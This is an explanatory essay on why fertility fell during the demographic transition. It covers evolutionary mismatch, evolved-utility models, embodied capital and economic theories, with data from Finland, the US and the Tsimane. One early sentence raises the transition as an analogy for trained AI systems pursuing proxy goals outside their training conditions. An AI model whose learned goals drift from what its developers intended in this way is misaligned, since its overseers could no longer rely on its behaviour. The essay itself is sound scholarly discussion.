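# The demographic transition as a case of evolved preferences diverging from fitness

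## The fall in fertility and why it is an evolutionary puzzle

The demographic transition is the fall in a population's death and birth rates as its economy develops. Almost every country has completed it or is partway through. The death rate usually falls first, as food, sanitation and medical care improve. The birth rate stays high for a while, so the population grows fast, and then it falls too. Demographers often call this account "demographic transition theory", but Sear, Lawson and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding variation in human fertility* that it describes a sequence without giving a cause.

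The fall in births is a puzzle for biologists because natural selection spreads traits that lead to more descendants, yet people with more food, better health and safer children than their ancestors went on to have fewer babies. The transition has become the best-known example of evolved motives that stopped serving reproduction when the environment changed, and some writers on AI safety cite it as a precedent for what trained AI systems may do outside the conditions of their training. This argument involves three claims that each need separate evidence: that people have fewer children than would maximise their fitness, that evolved motives explain why, and that the lesson carries over to AI.

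### How far births have fallen

The usual measure of fertility is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and had children at the current rate for each age. Where few children die, a generation replaces itself at a rate of about 2.1, called the replacement level.

Fertility began to fall in France in the late eighteenth century, roughly a hundred years before it did in neighbouring countries. In most of Europe, the decline began in about 1880 and continued until around 1970. In much of Asia and Latin America it began in the 1960s, and in parts of both regions it was faster than demographers had expected. The decline has not been steady. Rich countries had a baby boom after the Second World War, and fertility has stopped falling in some African populations.

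Finnish church registers show the fall in fertility in individual families. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* (Liu, Rotkirch and Lummaa, 2012) followed 1,947 mothers from three parishes who had their first child between 1880 and 1979.

| Decade of first birth | Births per mother | Share of children alive at 15 | Children per mother who had children themselves |
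|---|---|---|---|
| 1880s | 5.3 | 73% | 2.0 |
| 1910s | 4.5 | 85% | 2.4 |
| 1940s | 2.6 | 93% | 1.6 |
| 1970s | 2.1 | 99% | 1.8 |

Better survival accounts for some of the decline, since parents needed fewer births to raise the same number of children to adulthood. But births multiplied by survival still give nearly four children alive at fifteen for a mother of the 1880s, against about two for a mother of the 1970s. The last column stays near two because many of the earlier children grew up but never became parents. That column is also the least reliable, because only a third of the mothers had complete records of their children's reproduction and the sample leaves out women who had no children.

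World fertility was about 5.3 births per woman in 1963, according to *Demographics of World* on the compilation site StatisticsTimes. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 for the most recent estimate, while the UN Population Fund's 2026 report gives 2.2. More than two-thirds of people already live in countries where fertility is below replacement level, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy*.

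The UN projects that world fertility will fall below replacement in 2036. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think it probably already has, according to an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). These positions are closer than they sound, because world fertility has fallen by only about 0.03 children per woman a year since 1990. At that pace, an error of 0.1 in the estimate shifts the date it falls below replacement by three years or more.

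Taiwan's fertility rate, one of the lowest of any country, fell from 3.71 in 1971 to 0.695 in 2025, a third of replacement level, according to interior ministry figures in 高嘉和's *婚育國安危機1* (2026). The same Taiwanese newspaper report puts South Korea's rate at 0.8. Low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries. The Philippines' national survey found a rate of 1.7 in 2025, down from 2.7 eight years earlier, according to Philstar's *UN agency: 29% of Filipinos are aged 10-24* (2026).

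Sear and colleagues compare 70 "natural-fertility" populations, in which couples do not deliberately stop at some number of children, with 70 "controlled-fertility" populations, in which they do. Women average 6.1 children in the first group and 2.6 in the second. The natural-fertility populations differ among themselves by up to 6.5 children, nearly twice the gap between the two averages. Even 6.1 is well below the physical maximum, which demographers put at about 15 for a woman who began as soon as she was able, never breastfed and continued until menopause. People were having fewer children than they could long before the transition, so that alone is not the puzzle.

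### Fitness and births

Fitness means a person's long-run genetic contribution to later generations, relative to others in the population. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it from counts of descendants. In *When not to have another baby*, Mace (2014) uses a broader measure, inclusive fitness, which also counts other relatives, weighted by closeness of kinship. By this measure, a childless aunt who helps to raise her nieces still has some fitness.

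A woman's relative fitness is the number of her children who themselves reproduce, *W*, divided by the population average, *W̄*. Two such children give her a relative fitness of 0.5 where the average is four, and about 1.7 where the average is 1.2. Selection works on these differences between people, which can persist however low the average goes. Stulp, Sear and Barrett (2016), in *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, use this point against the popular idea that modern medicine has ended natural selection. Even if nearly every child survives, people can still differ greatly in how many children they have.

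It also limits what we can conclude from the Finnish figures. An average that stays near two reproducing children is equally compatible with mothers having had the number of children that maximized their fitness and with their having had far too few. To decide between these, we would need to know whether mothers of four had more reproducing children than mothers of two in the same decade, and whether that lead lasted into later generations.

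Having more babies does not always mean having more descendants. Blurton Jones's model of birth spacing among the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, is an early example. !Kung women carried their small children and the food they gathered over long distances. He hypothesized that long gaps between births let a woman balance the two loads and helped her children survive. More generally, Mace observes that a creature that reproduced at the maximum rate would fail, because births wear out the mother and siblings compete for what their parents can give.

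Researchers often measure fitness by lifetime reproductive success, the number of children, or of surviving children, that a person has. Stulp and colleagues warn that even this measure can mislead. Having a large family may reduce the number of children that the next generation has. The measure also misleads when a population is growing or shrinking. In a growing population, a child born early makes up a larger share of the total than a child born late and can start a family sooner, so a well-timed birth may add more to fitness than an extra one.

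### What a motive aims at and why selection built it

People don't need to care about fitness for selection to shape their behaviour. Biologists distinguish the proximate explanation of a behaviour, meaning the mechanisms and cues that produce it, from the ultimate explanation, meaning the way it raised fitness. The proximate explanation of eating is hunger, and the ultimate explanation is that ancestors who felt hunger out-reproduced those who did not. Hunger is an evolved motive, a want or aversion that selection built because acting on it raised fitness in past environments. The things people want, such as food, sex and standing among their neighbours, are proxies for fitness. People pursue them instead of fitness itself because the two used to go together.

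The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Donald Symons built a research programme on this distinction. In their view, organisms execute adaptations and do not calculate fitness. A person making a choice cannot tell how many great-grandchildren it will bring, so selection could only build mechanisms that respond to available cues. When the environment changes quickly, these mechanisms keep responding to the cues they evolved to use, and the resulting behaviour may no longer serve fitness. Mismatch, which Mace also calls evolutionary lag, is a loss of fitness that occurs because the environment differs from the one in which a trait evolved.

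The evolutionary psychologists also argued that if modern behaviour no longer tracks fitness, comparing how many children modern people have ("counting babies", as it was then called) can identify neither the underlying mechanism nor the behaviour that selection used to favour. They concluded that researchers should study the psychology directly, which started a long dispute about method.

Human behavioural ecologists disagreed. They study how far behaviour serves survival and reproduction in the conditions people actually live in, and they start by assuming that people are flexible enough to find ways to maximise fitness, even in new surroundings. Whether people do so in industrial societies was, for them, an empirical question. The demographer Daniel Vining had sharpened it in 1986 by arguing that high status no longer brought more children. But as Stulp and colleagues admit, many behavioural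 ecologists also suspected that industrial populations were not maximising fitness, and for years mostly studied small-scale societies instead.

Paul Turke made what is probably the best reply on the ecologists' side. He argued that a good way to discover which cues the mechanisms respond to is to work out where behaviour is adaptive and where it is not. Stulp and colleagues add that mismatch is by definition a claim about fitness, which seems hard to dispute. A modern city may expose an old mechanism to strange cues, but there is no mismatch unless fitness falls, and nobody can know whether it has fallen without measuring it. The psychologists are still right that mechanism matters, because a count of children cannot show whether a couple stopped at two because they feared poverty, wanted to get ahead, or did what their friends were doing. Both camps largely accept that humans have no general-purpose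 drive to maximise fitness, so they disagreed mostly over which evidence to collect, and a claim of mismatch needs evidence about both fitness and mechanism.

### The puzzle and four answers to it

The first part of the puzzle is that births fell as resources grew. Life-history theory, the branch of evolutionary biology that studies how organisms divide their effort among growth, survival and reproduction, suggests that an animal with more resources should use some of them to have more offspring. People in high-fertility societies roughly fit this prediction. Sear and colleagues cite a substantial body of work in which wealthier men and women in these societies have more children.

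The second part of the puzzle is that in many historical declines, well-off and educated people already had small families while poorer people still had large ones. If a shortage of resources had held births down, the poor should have had the smaller families. This pattern is only a tendency of past transitions. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall has come mainly in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women.

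There are four main families of explanation:

- **Prices and returns.** Economic development makes children more expensive and schooling more rewarding, so parents whose preferences have not changed choose fewer children and spend more on each.
- **Adaptive restraint.** Where competition is stiff, a few well-provided children may leave more descendants in the long run than many poorly provided ones, in which case small families maximise fitness after all.
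- **Cultural spread.** People copy those with prestige, and once the routes to prestige compete with raising children, the people worth copying have small families.
- **Mismatch.** Motives that used to lead to many descendants now lead to few, as in Hillard Kaplan's theory that parents go on investing in each child well past the point where it pays in grandchildren.

The last three come from a 1998 review by the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, which Sear and colleagues credit with setting the agenda for later research. Unlike the others, the economic answer explains only what changed couples' incentives. It doesn't explain why couples weigh those incentives as they do, or whether their families are smaller than would maximize their fitness. It is therefore compatible with either adaptive restraint or mismatch.

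### What the mismatch reading has to show

To establish that a low birth rate reflects mismatch, one must first show that fertility is below the fitness optimum, meaning that people who have more children than their contemporaries in similar circumstances leave more descendants over several generations. If a third child takes enough away from the first two, having two may leave the most descendants, and mismatch would not be needed to explain why parents stop there.

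The case also requires a motive that once tracked fitness, and the evidence for one from before the transition is not clear-cut. Sear and colleagues report that the few direct tests in natural-fertility populations found the highest fitness among the women with the most children, which implies that most women in those populations had too few children to maximize their fitness. The tests may have covered too few generations, or taken too little account of women whose health or circumstances made another birth dangerous. If not, part of the shortfall predates the transition, and modern conditions cannot explain all of it.

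Finally, an environmental change must have broken the link between the motive and fitness, and it must have come at the right time. The contraceptive pill, which separates sex from reproduction, may have deepened the fall in fertility but cannot have begun it, because it went on sale only in 1960. Finnish mothers who started their families in the 1940s, most of whom had finished having children by 1960, averaged 2.6 births, while their predecessors in the 1880s averaged 5.3. The French decline began even earlier. Couples achieved it with withdrawal, abstinence and whatever other methods they had, which suggests that many of them wanted fewer children well before doctors could offer a reliable method. A mismatch account therefore needs an earlier change, such as the drop in child deaths or the rising value of education, and an explanation of why people with old motives would respond to it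 by having fewer children than would maximise their fitness.

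## Why selection could build motives for things other than children

People want good meals, comfort and admiration for their own sake. Yet natural selection depends on descendants, so it might seem bound to produce people who want only descendants and value food, sex and money purely as ways of getting them. A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias quotes a passage in which the economist Ted Bergstrom argued similarly that selection should favour people who treat their own consumption as a means of reproduction. In *Consumption and fitness*, Collins describes a talk in which Alan Grafen raised this problem about an economic model by Robert Barro and Gary Becker. People in the model want both consumption and children, and Grafen asked what the consumption was for in evolutionary terms.

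### Wants as a substitute for knowledge

One answer is that people have too few children to learn from experience which choices produce more of them. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example with two options. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the odds reversed. A person who tries each once, commits to whichever produced more and tosses a coin after a tie will commit to B a third of the time. People who learn this way average 1.56 offspring, against 1.67 for people with an inborn preference for A. The difference compounds, so if the two types start out equal in number, those with the inborn preference will outnumber the learners two to one after ten generations.

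Real choices are harder. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that about 2% of random sexual encounters lead to a successful birth, and the chance varies with the mate's age and health. A person who wanted children but had no sex drive would need to know all this. A woman also couldn't work out which nutrients help a pregnancy by trying different diets and counting healthy babies. Mutations can change a taste far more easily than they can give people this knowledge. If people who like carrots a little more leave more descendants, the liking spreads, however complicated the biochemistry of vitamin A is.

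In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent either accepts an option, such as eating some food, or rejects it. Accepting leads to success, meaning survival for long enough to reproduce, with probability *p*, and rejecting leads to success with probability *q*. The agent sees only noisy signals of these probabilities, from which it forms an estimate *δ* of the difference *p* − *q*. It values success at 1 and failure at 0, and it also gets a pleasure *y* from the act of accepting, so it accepts whenever *y* + *δ* is above zero. Selection favours the *y* that makes success most likely, which satisfies

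E[*p* − *q* | *δ* = −*y*] = 0.

The pleasure should leave the agent undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. An agent that already judges borderline cases correctly does best with *y* = 0, meaning it needs no taste for food.

In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, eating a meal succeeds with probability *p*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent sees *p* accurately. Skipping the meal succeeds with probability *q* = 1/3, but the agent's signal about skipping is pure noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the two options look equally good to the agent, *p* averages 1/2, so eating is really better by 1/6. Adding a pleasure of *y* = 1/3 to eating corrects the mistake. The general formula in this example is *y* = 1 − 2*q*. If food becomes so plentiful that skipping a meal succeeds with probability 2/3, the best *y* is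 −1/3, a mild distaste, and an agent with the old pleasure will eat too much. They give the urge to put on twenty pounds of fat before winter as a real case of an outdated taste.

The pleasure makes up for the agent's errors, so its strength need not match the importance of the act. People who enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need a separate taste for courtship. The same reasoning probably applies to births, although Samuelson and Swinkels don't discuss contraception or low fertility. Where couples had no good way to prevent pregnancy, sex led to babies whether or not anyone wanted a large family, so a desire for many births would have made little difference. Looking after a baby is different, because the harm from neglect may come too late for a parent to learn from it. We would therefore expect people to have strong desires for sex and for their children's welfare, but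 perhaps only a weak desire for many children.

Some couples reduced their families by withdrawal and abstinence. They gave up some sexual satisfaction to avoid another child, so some other desire must have weighed against having one. The commenter on Overcoming Bias who quoted Bergstrom left these couples out. The commenter thought the sex drive was enough to resolve the evolutionary puzzle, because people still want sex as much as ever and "there has been no 'sex drive transition'".

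### What people inherit and what they can see for themselves

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, separate two kinds of information. Generations of ancestors have in effect tested whether fatty food is worth eating, while only the living person can see where today's food is. In their simplest example, the best choice *x* is a weighted average of an ancestral estimate *s* and the person's own evidence *t*:

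*x* = *λs* + (1 − *λ*)*t*,

where *λ* is the ancestral estimate's share of the total precision. The person cannot consult *s* directly. A utility function that adds a penalty for straying from *s*, with weight *λ*/(1 − *λ*), to the value of offspring produces the right choice anyway. Someone with this utility function gives up some offspring, by their own estimate, in order to stay close to what worked for their ancestors.

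Rayo and Robson illustrate the weights with the example of a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous in total because there are so many of them to cross. Ancestral experience is a good guide to large carnivores almost everywhere, but whether to cross a particular river depends on local conditions.

Their formula also shows how far behaviour lags behind a change in the environment, though they do not work this out. Suppose the best choice moves away from *s* by an amount *D* and the person's own evidence follows it exactly. The person's choice then moves by only (1 − *λ*)*D*, which is a tenth of the distance when *λ* is 0.9. The desires that served people best in a stable environment are therefore the slowest to adjust when it changes.

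A desire for status, or at least for keeping up with others, can arise in the same way. In an extension of the model, two people choose in turn, and the second can see the first person's choice but not his evidence. The utility function that serves her best includes a desire to stay close to his choice. A parent with such a desire would spend more on each child when the neighbours did, even if the extra spending no longer helped anyone leave descendants.

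Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition as prima facie evidence that people readily sacrifice expected offspring for other goods, and they remark that contraception may have made the old mechanism less than optimal. But they don't model fertility decline, so the transition illustrates their premise and is not a result they derive. It is also a weaker example than it looks, because they count offspring after adjusting for quality. A fall in births therefore shows a sacrifice only if any improvement in the remaining children's chances of reproducing is too small to make up for it.

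### Money as well as children

Selection may also favour a desire for money, because parents can pass wealth to their children. In *For Love or Money*, Rogers (1995) asks which reproductive strategies natural selection favours when wealth can be inherited. A parent cannot maximise both the number of children and the wealth of each. Rogers argues that the number of children is therefore a poor definition of fitness, since parents with fewer but wealthier children may have more descendants in the long run.

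Suppose one parent divides an estate among six children, and another divides an equal estate between two. If an heir to a sixth of the estate can raise one child and an heir to half of it can raise four, the larger family produces six grandchildren and the smaller one eight. Under such conditions, some desire for wealth would serve fitness better than a desire for children alone. Collins, in *Evolutionary psychology, fertility and economic ambition*, quotes an older argument that in most societies a person without acquisitive instincts would be as unsuccessful at reproducing as a person without sexual ones. The passage adds that selection also acts against people in whom either instinct is too strong.

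*Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (Rogers 1994) gives a condition that applies to any pair of goods, and so to how strong the desire for wealth should be. If no mutation that alters people's preferences could spread, people must be willing to trade one good for another at the rate that leaves their fitness unchanged. Rogers used this condition to study patience and arrived at a long-term interest rate of about 2% a year.

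Parents who forgo a third child to leave more to the other two are still acting in line with fitness if the inheritance adds at least as many descendants as the third child would have. Their motives have diverged from fitness if the inheritance adds fewer and they still prefer it. So a desire for wealth is a sign of mismatch only if people now give up more descendants for wealth than the wealth adds.

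### Embodied capital

Hillard Kaplan's theory of embodied capital explains how that could have happened. Embodied capital is the strength, health, skill and knowledge that investment builds up in a person. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003), in *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility*, use the idea to describe two choices an organism faces. The first is whether to reproduce now or to grow or learn first. The second, the quantity–quality trade-off, is whether to have more offspring or invest more in each, where quality means an offspring's ability to survive and reproduce.

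Human foragers invest an unusual amount in their children because they live on foods that take years to learn to obtain. Chimpanzees feed themselves from about the age of six. Hunter-gatherers eat more food than they produce until late adolescence or early adulthood, and do not reach their peak at obtaining the most difficult foods until their mid-thirties. Parents and grandparents make up the shortfall. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002), in *Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility*, argue that selection therefore made people sensitive to how much a child would gain from further learning and support.

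This psychology affected births through food. A woman's chance of conceiving depends on how well she eats, how much energy she uses and how long she breastfeeds. When a family produced more food than its existing children needed, the mother's energy reserves rose and she conceived sooner. When the children needed longer support, less food was left for her and the gap between births grew. Couples therefore only had to provide for the children they had, without aiming for any particular number. As long as all wealth was food, a psychology that motivated people to produce as much of it as possible would also tend to maximise fitness.

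Land, cattle and money can break the connection between resources and births because they are stored outside the body. Having more of them doesn't directly trigger ovulation, and nothing ensures that the family will eventually use them to have more children. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that people who consider their future wealth may keep accumulating it and have fewer children as a result. Modern food supplies would allow most women to have many children, but couples prevent the pregnancies.

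Kaplan and colleagues add two changes that led parents to invest more in each child. Skilled work paid more in industrial economies, so schooling brought a higher return. Death rates also fell, which gave an educated child more years of earnings but made each birth more expensive. A couple with six babies who would once have expected to raise three now had to pay to raise all six. Wealthy parents lost fewer children and had better access to education, so they gained more from investing and were the first to have small families. Poorer parents followed as public health and schools improved.

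Kaplan and colleagues explain the later fall below replacement level mainly by delay, which would make part of today's low fertility unintended. Couples still aim for about two children, but they spend years on education and training and take longer to choose a partner. By the time they start, some can no longer have as many children as they want. With effective contraception, fewer couples exceed their target and make up for those who fall short.

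The theory's main attraction is that it describes a specific link that worked among foragers and can fail elsewhere. But farmers and herders held wealth outside the body, in land and cattle, for thousands of years before births fell, and in high-fertility societies richer people still tend to have more children. The break between wealth and ovulation may have made low fertility possible, but the return on schooling and the fall in mortality have to explain its timing. On those points the theory is close to Becker's economic model, from which Kaplan and colleagues borrow part of their reasoning. Theirs is a mismatch theory because they claim that parents' investment produces more wealth, and fewer descendants, than would maximise fitness.

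The timing also fits the theory poorly in France, where births began to fall before the nineteenth-century improvements in public health that Kaplan and colleagues describe. They expected fertility below replacement to be largely confined to the more educated, but fertility has recently declined among less educated women in poorer countries too. Their prediction was chiefly about the United States, so these declines count more against a general version of the theory than against the original. They tested parts of the theory on American survey data, including a sample of men in Albuquerque, and regard the results as supportive but not definitive.

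### How one motive can give two different results

A small model shows how parents' motives can stay the same while their effect on fitness changes. Its numbers are invented rather than fitted to data. It follows the standard reasoning of Smith and Fretwell's 1974 model, in which selection maximises the number of offspring that survive to breed.

A parent has *R* = 12 units of resources and spends *x* on each child, which pays for *R*/*x* births. Each child grows up and breeds with probability *x*²/(*x*² + *k*²), where *k* is the amount of spending that gives an even chance. The first small amounts do little good, further spending helps a lot, and then the benefit levels off. The expected number of breeding children is

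*W* = (*R*/*x*) · *x*²/(*x*² + *k*²) = *Rx*/(*x*² + *k*²),

which is highest when *x* = *k*. With *k* = 2, the best plan is to spend two units on each of six children, three of whom breed.

Now suppose that parents want as many children of good standing as possible, meaning roughly children who are healthy, respected and able to support a household, rather than children who will reproduce. In the past, a child's chance of good standing was the same as its chance of reproducing, so this motive also led to six births, and an observer could not have told it apart from a desire for descendants.

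Conditions then change. *k* for breeding drops to 0.5 because almost any child can survive and breed, but *k* for standing rises to 4 because good standing takes a long education. Parents with the old motive now have three children and spend four units on each.

| Conditions | Births | Children who breed | Children of good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past, 12 units | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Present, 12 units, following the motive | 3 | 2.95 | 1.5 |
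| Present, 12 units, eight births instead | 8 | 7.2 | 0.99 |
| Present, 24 units, following the motive | 6 | 5.91 | 3 |

Eight births would produce more than twice as many children who go on to reproduce. The formula's maximum is 24 births, but no woman could manage that many, so eight is a fairer comparison. But the parents want children of good standing, and eight births would leave them with fewer of those, so their choice is not a mistake given what they want.

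The fall in births and the loss of fitness have different causes here. If only the cost of standing had risen, births would still have dropped from six to three, but parents would have had 2.4 breeding children, not far below the best possible 3. If only breeding had become easier, parents would still have had six births, with 5.65 breeding children. Both changes are needed to produce a small family that is also far below the optimum. Together they barely change the number of breeding children, which goes from 3 to 2.95, so a steady average like the one in the Finnish registers could hide a large shortfall.

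Greater wealth increases births in this model. Parents spend *k* on each child whatever their income, so they have *R*/*k* births, and doubling their resources takes them from three births back to six. For births to fall as people get richer, the cost of standing must rise faster than income. If income doubles while births go from six to two, that cost must have risen sixfold. *Low fertility in humans as the evolutionary outcome of snowballing resource games* (Hill and Reeve, 2005) reports that earlier attempts to model how selection could make richer people have fewer children all had the same problem, predicting that they would have more.

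The table counts only one generation, and Rogers's point about inheritance could reverse its result. Children with good standing might go on to have larger families themselves, or be the only ones whose descendants survive a crisis. The family with eight births loses its lead if each of its breeding children leaves less than about 41% as many descendants as each breeding child from the family of three. In that case, the motive would still serve fitness and there would be no mismatch.

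### The missing model of mismatch

Colleran (2016), in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, reviewed the evolutionary explanations and set aside the pure mismatch account, in which old drives for sex and status now operate amid abundance and contraception. She wrote that many evolutionary psychologists favour this account, but that there was "almost no theoretical work on fertility decline from this perspective". Her judgement doesn't cover Kaplan's theory, which she lists separately, though she notes that it relies partly on the same logic.

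The gap she describes lies between two bodies of work. Samuelson, Swinkels, Rayo and Robson have formal models of why people want things other than offspring, but these don't include a decision about family size. Kaplan and colleagues have models of how parents should divide resources among children, but their argument that money separates those investments from fitness is verbal. Economists have also modelled evolution and economic growth together. Collins (2015), for example, simulated a model by Oded Galor and Omer Moav in which natural selection contributes to the origin of growth. In that work selection changes people, whereas a mismatch model has to keep their motives fixed and change the environment.

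Newer work on evolved utility may help explain why the cost of standing should rise faster than income, which is the hardest part to explain. Robson and Robalino argue that because signals in the brain are noisy, the brain's valuation of outcomes should adapt to circumstances. People then get used to what they have, an effect known as the hedonic treadmill. If parents come to expect more for their children as they get richer, the cost of standing will rise with income. But births won't change if the cost only keeps pace with income, so something else must push it up faster, such as competition among parents for a limited number of good positions. A model would need a measure of that pressure that is independent of family size, because otherwise any fall in births could be attributed to a rise in the cost of standing.

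## Economic explanations that leave preferences unchanged

In 1960 Gary Becker asked why richer families did not have more children, even though they have more of most things they enjoy. Economists have since tried to explain why the cost of raising a child might rise faster than income. In the approach Becker began, people's tastes stay the same, and economic development changes the cost of children, their upbringing and everything else.

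Becker suspected at first that poorer couples had more children partly because they knew less about contraception. But the pattern has lasted. *Fertility Theories* (Jones, Schoonbroodt and Tertilt, 2010) gives figures for American wives born between 1826 and 1960, with husbands' incomes estimated from their occupations.

| Wife's birth years | Births per wife | Husband's annual income (2000 dollars) | Shortfall in births where income was 10% higher |
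|---|---|---|---|
| 1826–1830 | 5.6 | 4,154 | 3.3% |
| 1896–1900 | 2.8 | 16,616 | 5.0% |
| 1906–1910 | 2.3 | 20,255 | 4.2% |
| 1926–1930 | 3.1 | 30,097 | 1.7% |
| 1956–1960 | 1.8 | 54,517 | 2.2% |

If 10% more income also meant about 3% fewer births over time, the thirteenfold rise in income would have cut births from 5.6 to about 2.6, most of the actual fall. But the mothers of the baby boom, born in the late 1920s, had more children than women born twenty years earlier, although their husbands earned 50% more. A theory of the transition therefore needs to identify a more specific cause than income.

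### How spending on each child raises the price of another

Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, start from a family's budget:

*I* = *πnq* + *pz*

Here *I* is income, *n* is the number of children, *q* is the quality of each child and *π* is the price of a unit of quality. The family spends the rest on other goods *z* at price *p*. Economists use "quality" more loosely than biologists do, to mean things like a child's health and schooling.

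One more child costs *πq*, so another child is more expensive when parents spend more on each. One more unit of quality for every child costs *πn*, so quality is more expensive in a larger family. Suppose *π* is 1 and a family has four children with ten units of quality each. A fifth child would cost 10, and an extra unit for every child would cost 4. If the family instead had two children with twenty units each, it would spend the same in total, but another child would cost 20 and an extra unit for both would cost only 2.

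The interaction between the number of children and spending on each child can make births fall as income rises. If, at unchanged prices, richer parents would want better-educated children but not more of them, they spend more on schooling. That makes each child more expensive, so they have fewer. With fewer children, raising each child's schooling costs less in total, so they buy still more of it. Becker and Lewis assume only that demand for the quality of children grows much faster with income than demand for their number, as seems to happen with cars and houses. Better contraception or better-educated parents can start the same process, and a small initial change can have a large effect.

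Lam (2003), in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility*, warns against concluding that people have few children because children have become expensive. Parents who have two children and educate them expensively chose how much to spend as well as how many children to have, and could have had six and spent less on each. He thinks children today probably take a smaller share of their parents' lifetime income than children did a century ago. So the explanation has to begin with a change that parents did not choose.

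The linked prices are also not enough by themselves. Suppose a couple's utility is 0.7 ln *c* + 0.3 ln *n* + 0.15 ln *q*, where *c* is their own consumption, *n* is the number of children and *q* is spending on each child's schooling. Each child costs a fixed sum plus *q*. At any income, the couple does best by setting *q* equal to the fixed sum. Doubling their income then doubles their births and leaves each child's schooling unchanged, which is the opposite of what happened. Jones and colleagues find that adding a choice of quality produces fewer births at higher incomes only with further assumptions, much like those needed for the theory that raising children takes parents' time.

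### The cost of a mother's time

Raising a child takes time that a parent could spend earning. Suppose a mother has one unit of time, which she can sell at a wage *w*, and each child takes 0.1 of it. The family also has other income *y*. It chooses births *n* and consumption *c* to maximise

0.3 ln *n* + 0.7 ln *c*, subject to *c* = *y* + *w*(1 − 0.1*n*).

If she worked all the time, the family would have *y* + *w*. With this utility function it gives up 30% of that sum for children, each of whom costs 0.1*w* in lost earnings, so

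*n* = 0.3(*y* + *w*)/(0.1*w*) = 3(1 + *y*/*w*).

| Other income *y* | Mother's wage *w* | Earnings lost per child | Births |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 9 |

A higher wage makes the family richer, so it can afford more children, but it also makes each child more expensive. When only the mother's wage doubles, the second effect is stronger and births fall from 6 to 4.5. When the other income doubles too, the effects cancel and births stay at 6. Growth that raises all incomes in proportion therefore doesn't change family size in this example. Births fall only if growth changes relative prices, for example by raising women's wages faster than men's, or if children start to need more time.

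The result depends on the logarithmic utility function. If people are more willing to substitute goods for children than that function implies, higher wages reduce births even when every income grows at the same rate. Jones and colleagues show that the theory then works even if parents have no income besides wages, and that with a suitable parameter it reproduces the American pattern of about 3% fewer births for 10% more income. They also point out that almost every version of the theory assumes parents must look after their children themselves. If rich parents can hire nannies at a wage that doesn't rise with their own, a high salary is much less of an obstacle to a large family.

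Data from Brazil and South Africa provide some evidence that the time-cost theory is incomplete. Lam compared married women with different amounts of schooling, using surveys from Brazil in 1984 and of black South Africans in 1995–1998. Among women who worked, those with eight years of schooling earned about three times as much as those with none. Women with eight years of schooling also had over three fewer births in Brazil and about 0.75 fewer in South Africa. But a little over 30% of women worked at both levels of schooling, so the more educated women evidently weren't having fewer children in order to earn the higher wages.

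Educated mothers' children did stay in school longer. In Brazil, fifteen-year-olds whose mothers had twelve years of schooling were about four grades ahead of those whose mothers had none, and in South Africa about two. Lam concludes that educated mothers are better at raising educated children, and that they use this advantage to have fewer children and invest more in each. His evidence against the wage explanation is stronger than his evidence for this one. Schooling may also have changed what women wanted, whom they married or what they knew about contraception, and the survey comparisons can't fully separate these effects.

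Differences in how many children people want may also cause differences in income. Jones and colleagues describe a model in which some people want more children than others. Those who want large families expect to have less time for paid work, so they invest less in skills and earn less. This can explain why richer people have fewer children than poorer people at a given time, but not why births fell over time, unless preferences changed.

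### Fewer child deaths

When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to raise the family they want. Births should then fall after child mortality does, and the number of surviving children should stay roughly constant. The main difficulty is that the number of surviving children fell too, as in Finland. With the survival rate of the 1970s, Finnish mothers of the 1880s could have raised as many children with 1.4 fewer births each, but the actual fall was 3.2.

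Insurance against child deaths could explain more. Suppose a couple want to be at least 90% sure of having two surviving children and must choose the number of births in advance. If each child has a 73% chance of surviving, independently of the others, they need four births and will raise 2.9 children on average. If each child has a 99% chance, they need only two births, so lower mortality reduces the average number of surviving children by almost one. But couples who can wait and replace a child who dies need less insurance. Lower mortality also reduces what parents must spend for each child who survives, and by ordinary price reasoning this should make them want more surviving children.

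*A Model of Historical Evolution of Output and Population* (Bar and Leukhina, 2005) uses an economic model of England to attribute 60% of the fall in births per woman of childbearing age to the decline in deaths among the young. The figure depends on how the model represents parents' choices, so it is weaker evidence than observations of families that faced different risks of losing a child.

Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia, births stayed high after infant mortality fell. Kaplan, Hooper and colleagues, in *The Causal Relationship between Fertility and Infant Mortality*, followed births there from 2002 to 2010. After an infant died, the mother had her next baby at 2.8 times the usual rate, presumably because she stopped breastfeeding and ovulated sooner. Infant mortality had fallen steadily since 1990 and by 2009 was similar to the rate for Bolivia as a whole, about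 4–6%. Yet Tsimane fertility had changed little, at 8.8 births per woman, while the Bolivian rate had dropped from 6.6 in 1975 to 3.5. Faster births after an infant's death add little to total fertility once only about one infant in twenty dies.

Tsimane women who spoke fluent Spanish had their next birth at a 43% lower rate than women who spoke none. Fluency may reflect better access to jobs and schools, or contact with people who have small families. Either way, the difference suggests that something other than survival separates the Tsimane from other Bolivians.

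### Support in old age and the direction of wealth flows

Children can also be a source of income. According to the old-age security theory, parents without pensions or safe savings have children so that someone will support them in old age. Births should fall once parents can rely on pensions and bank savings instead.

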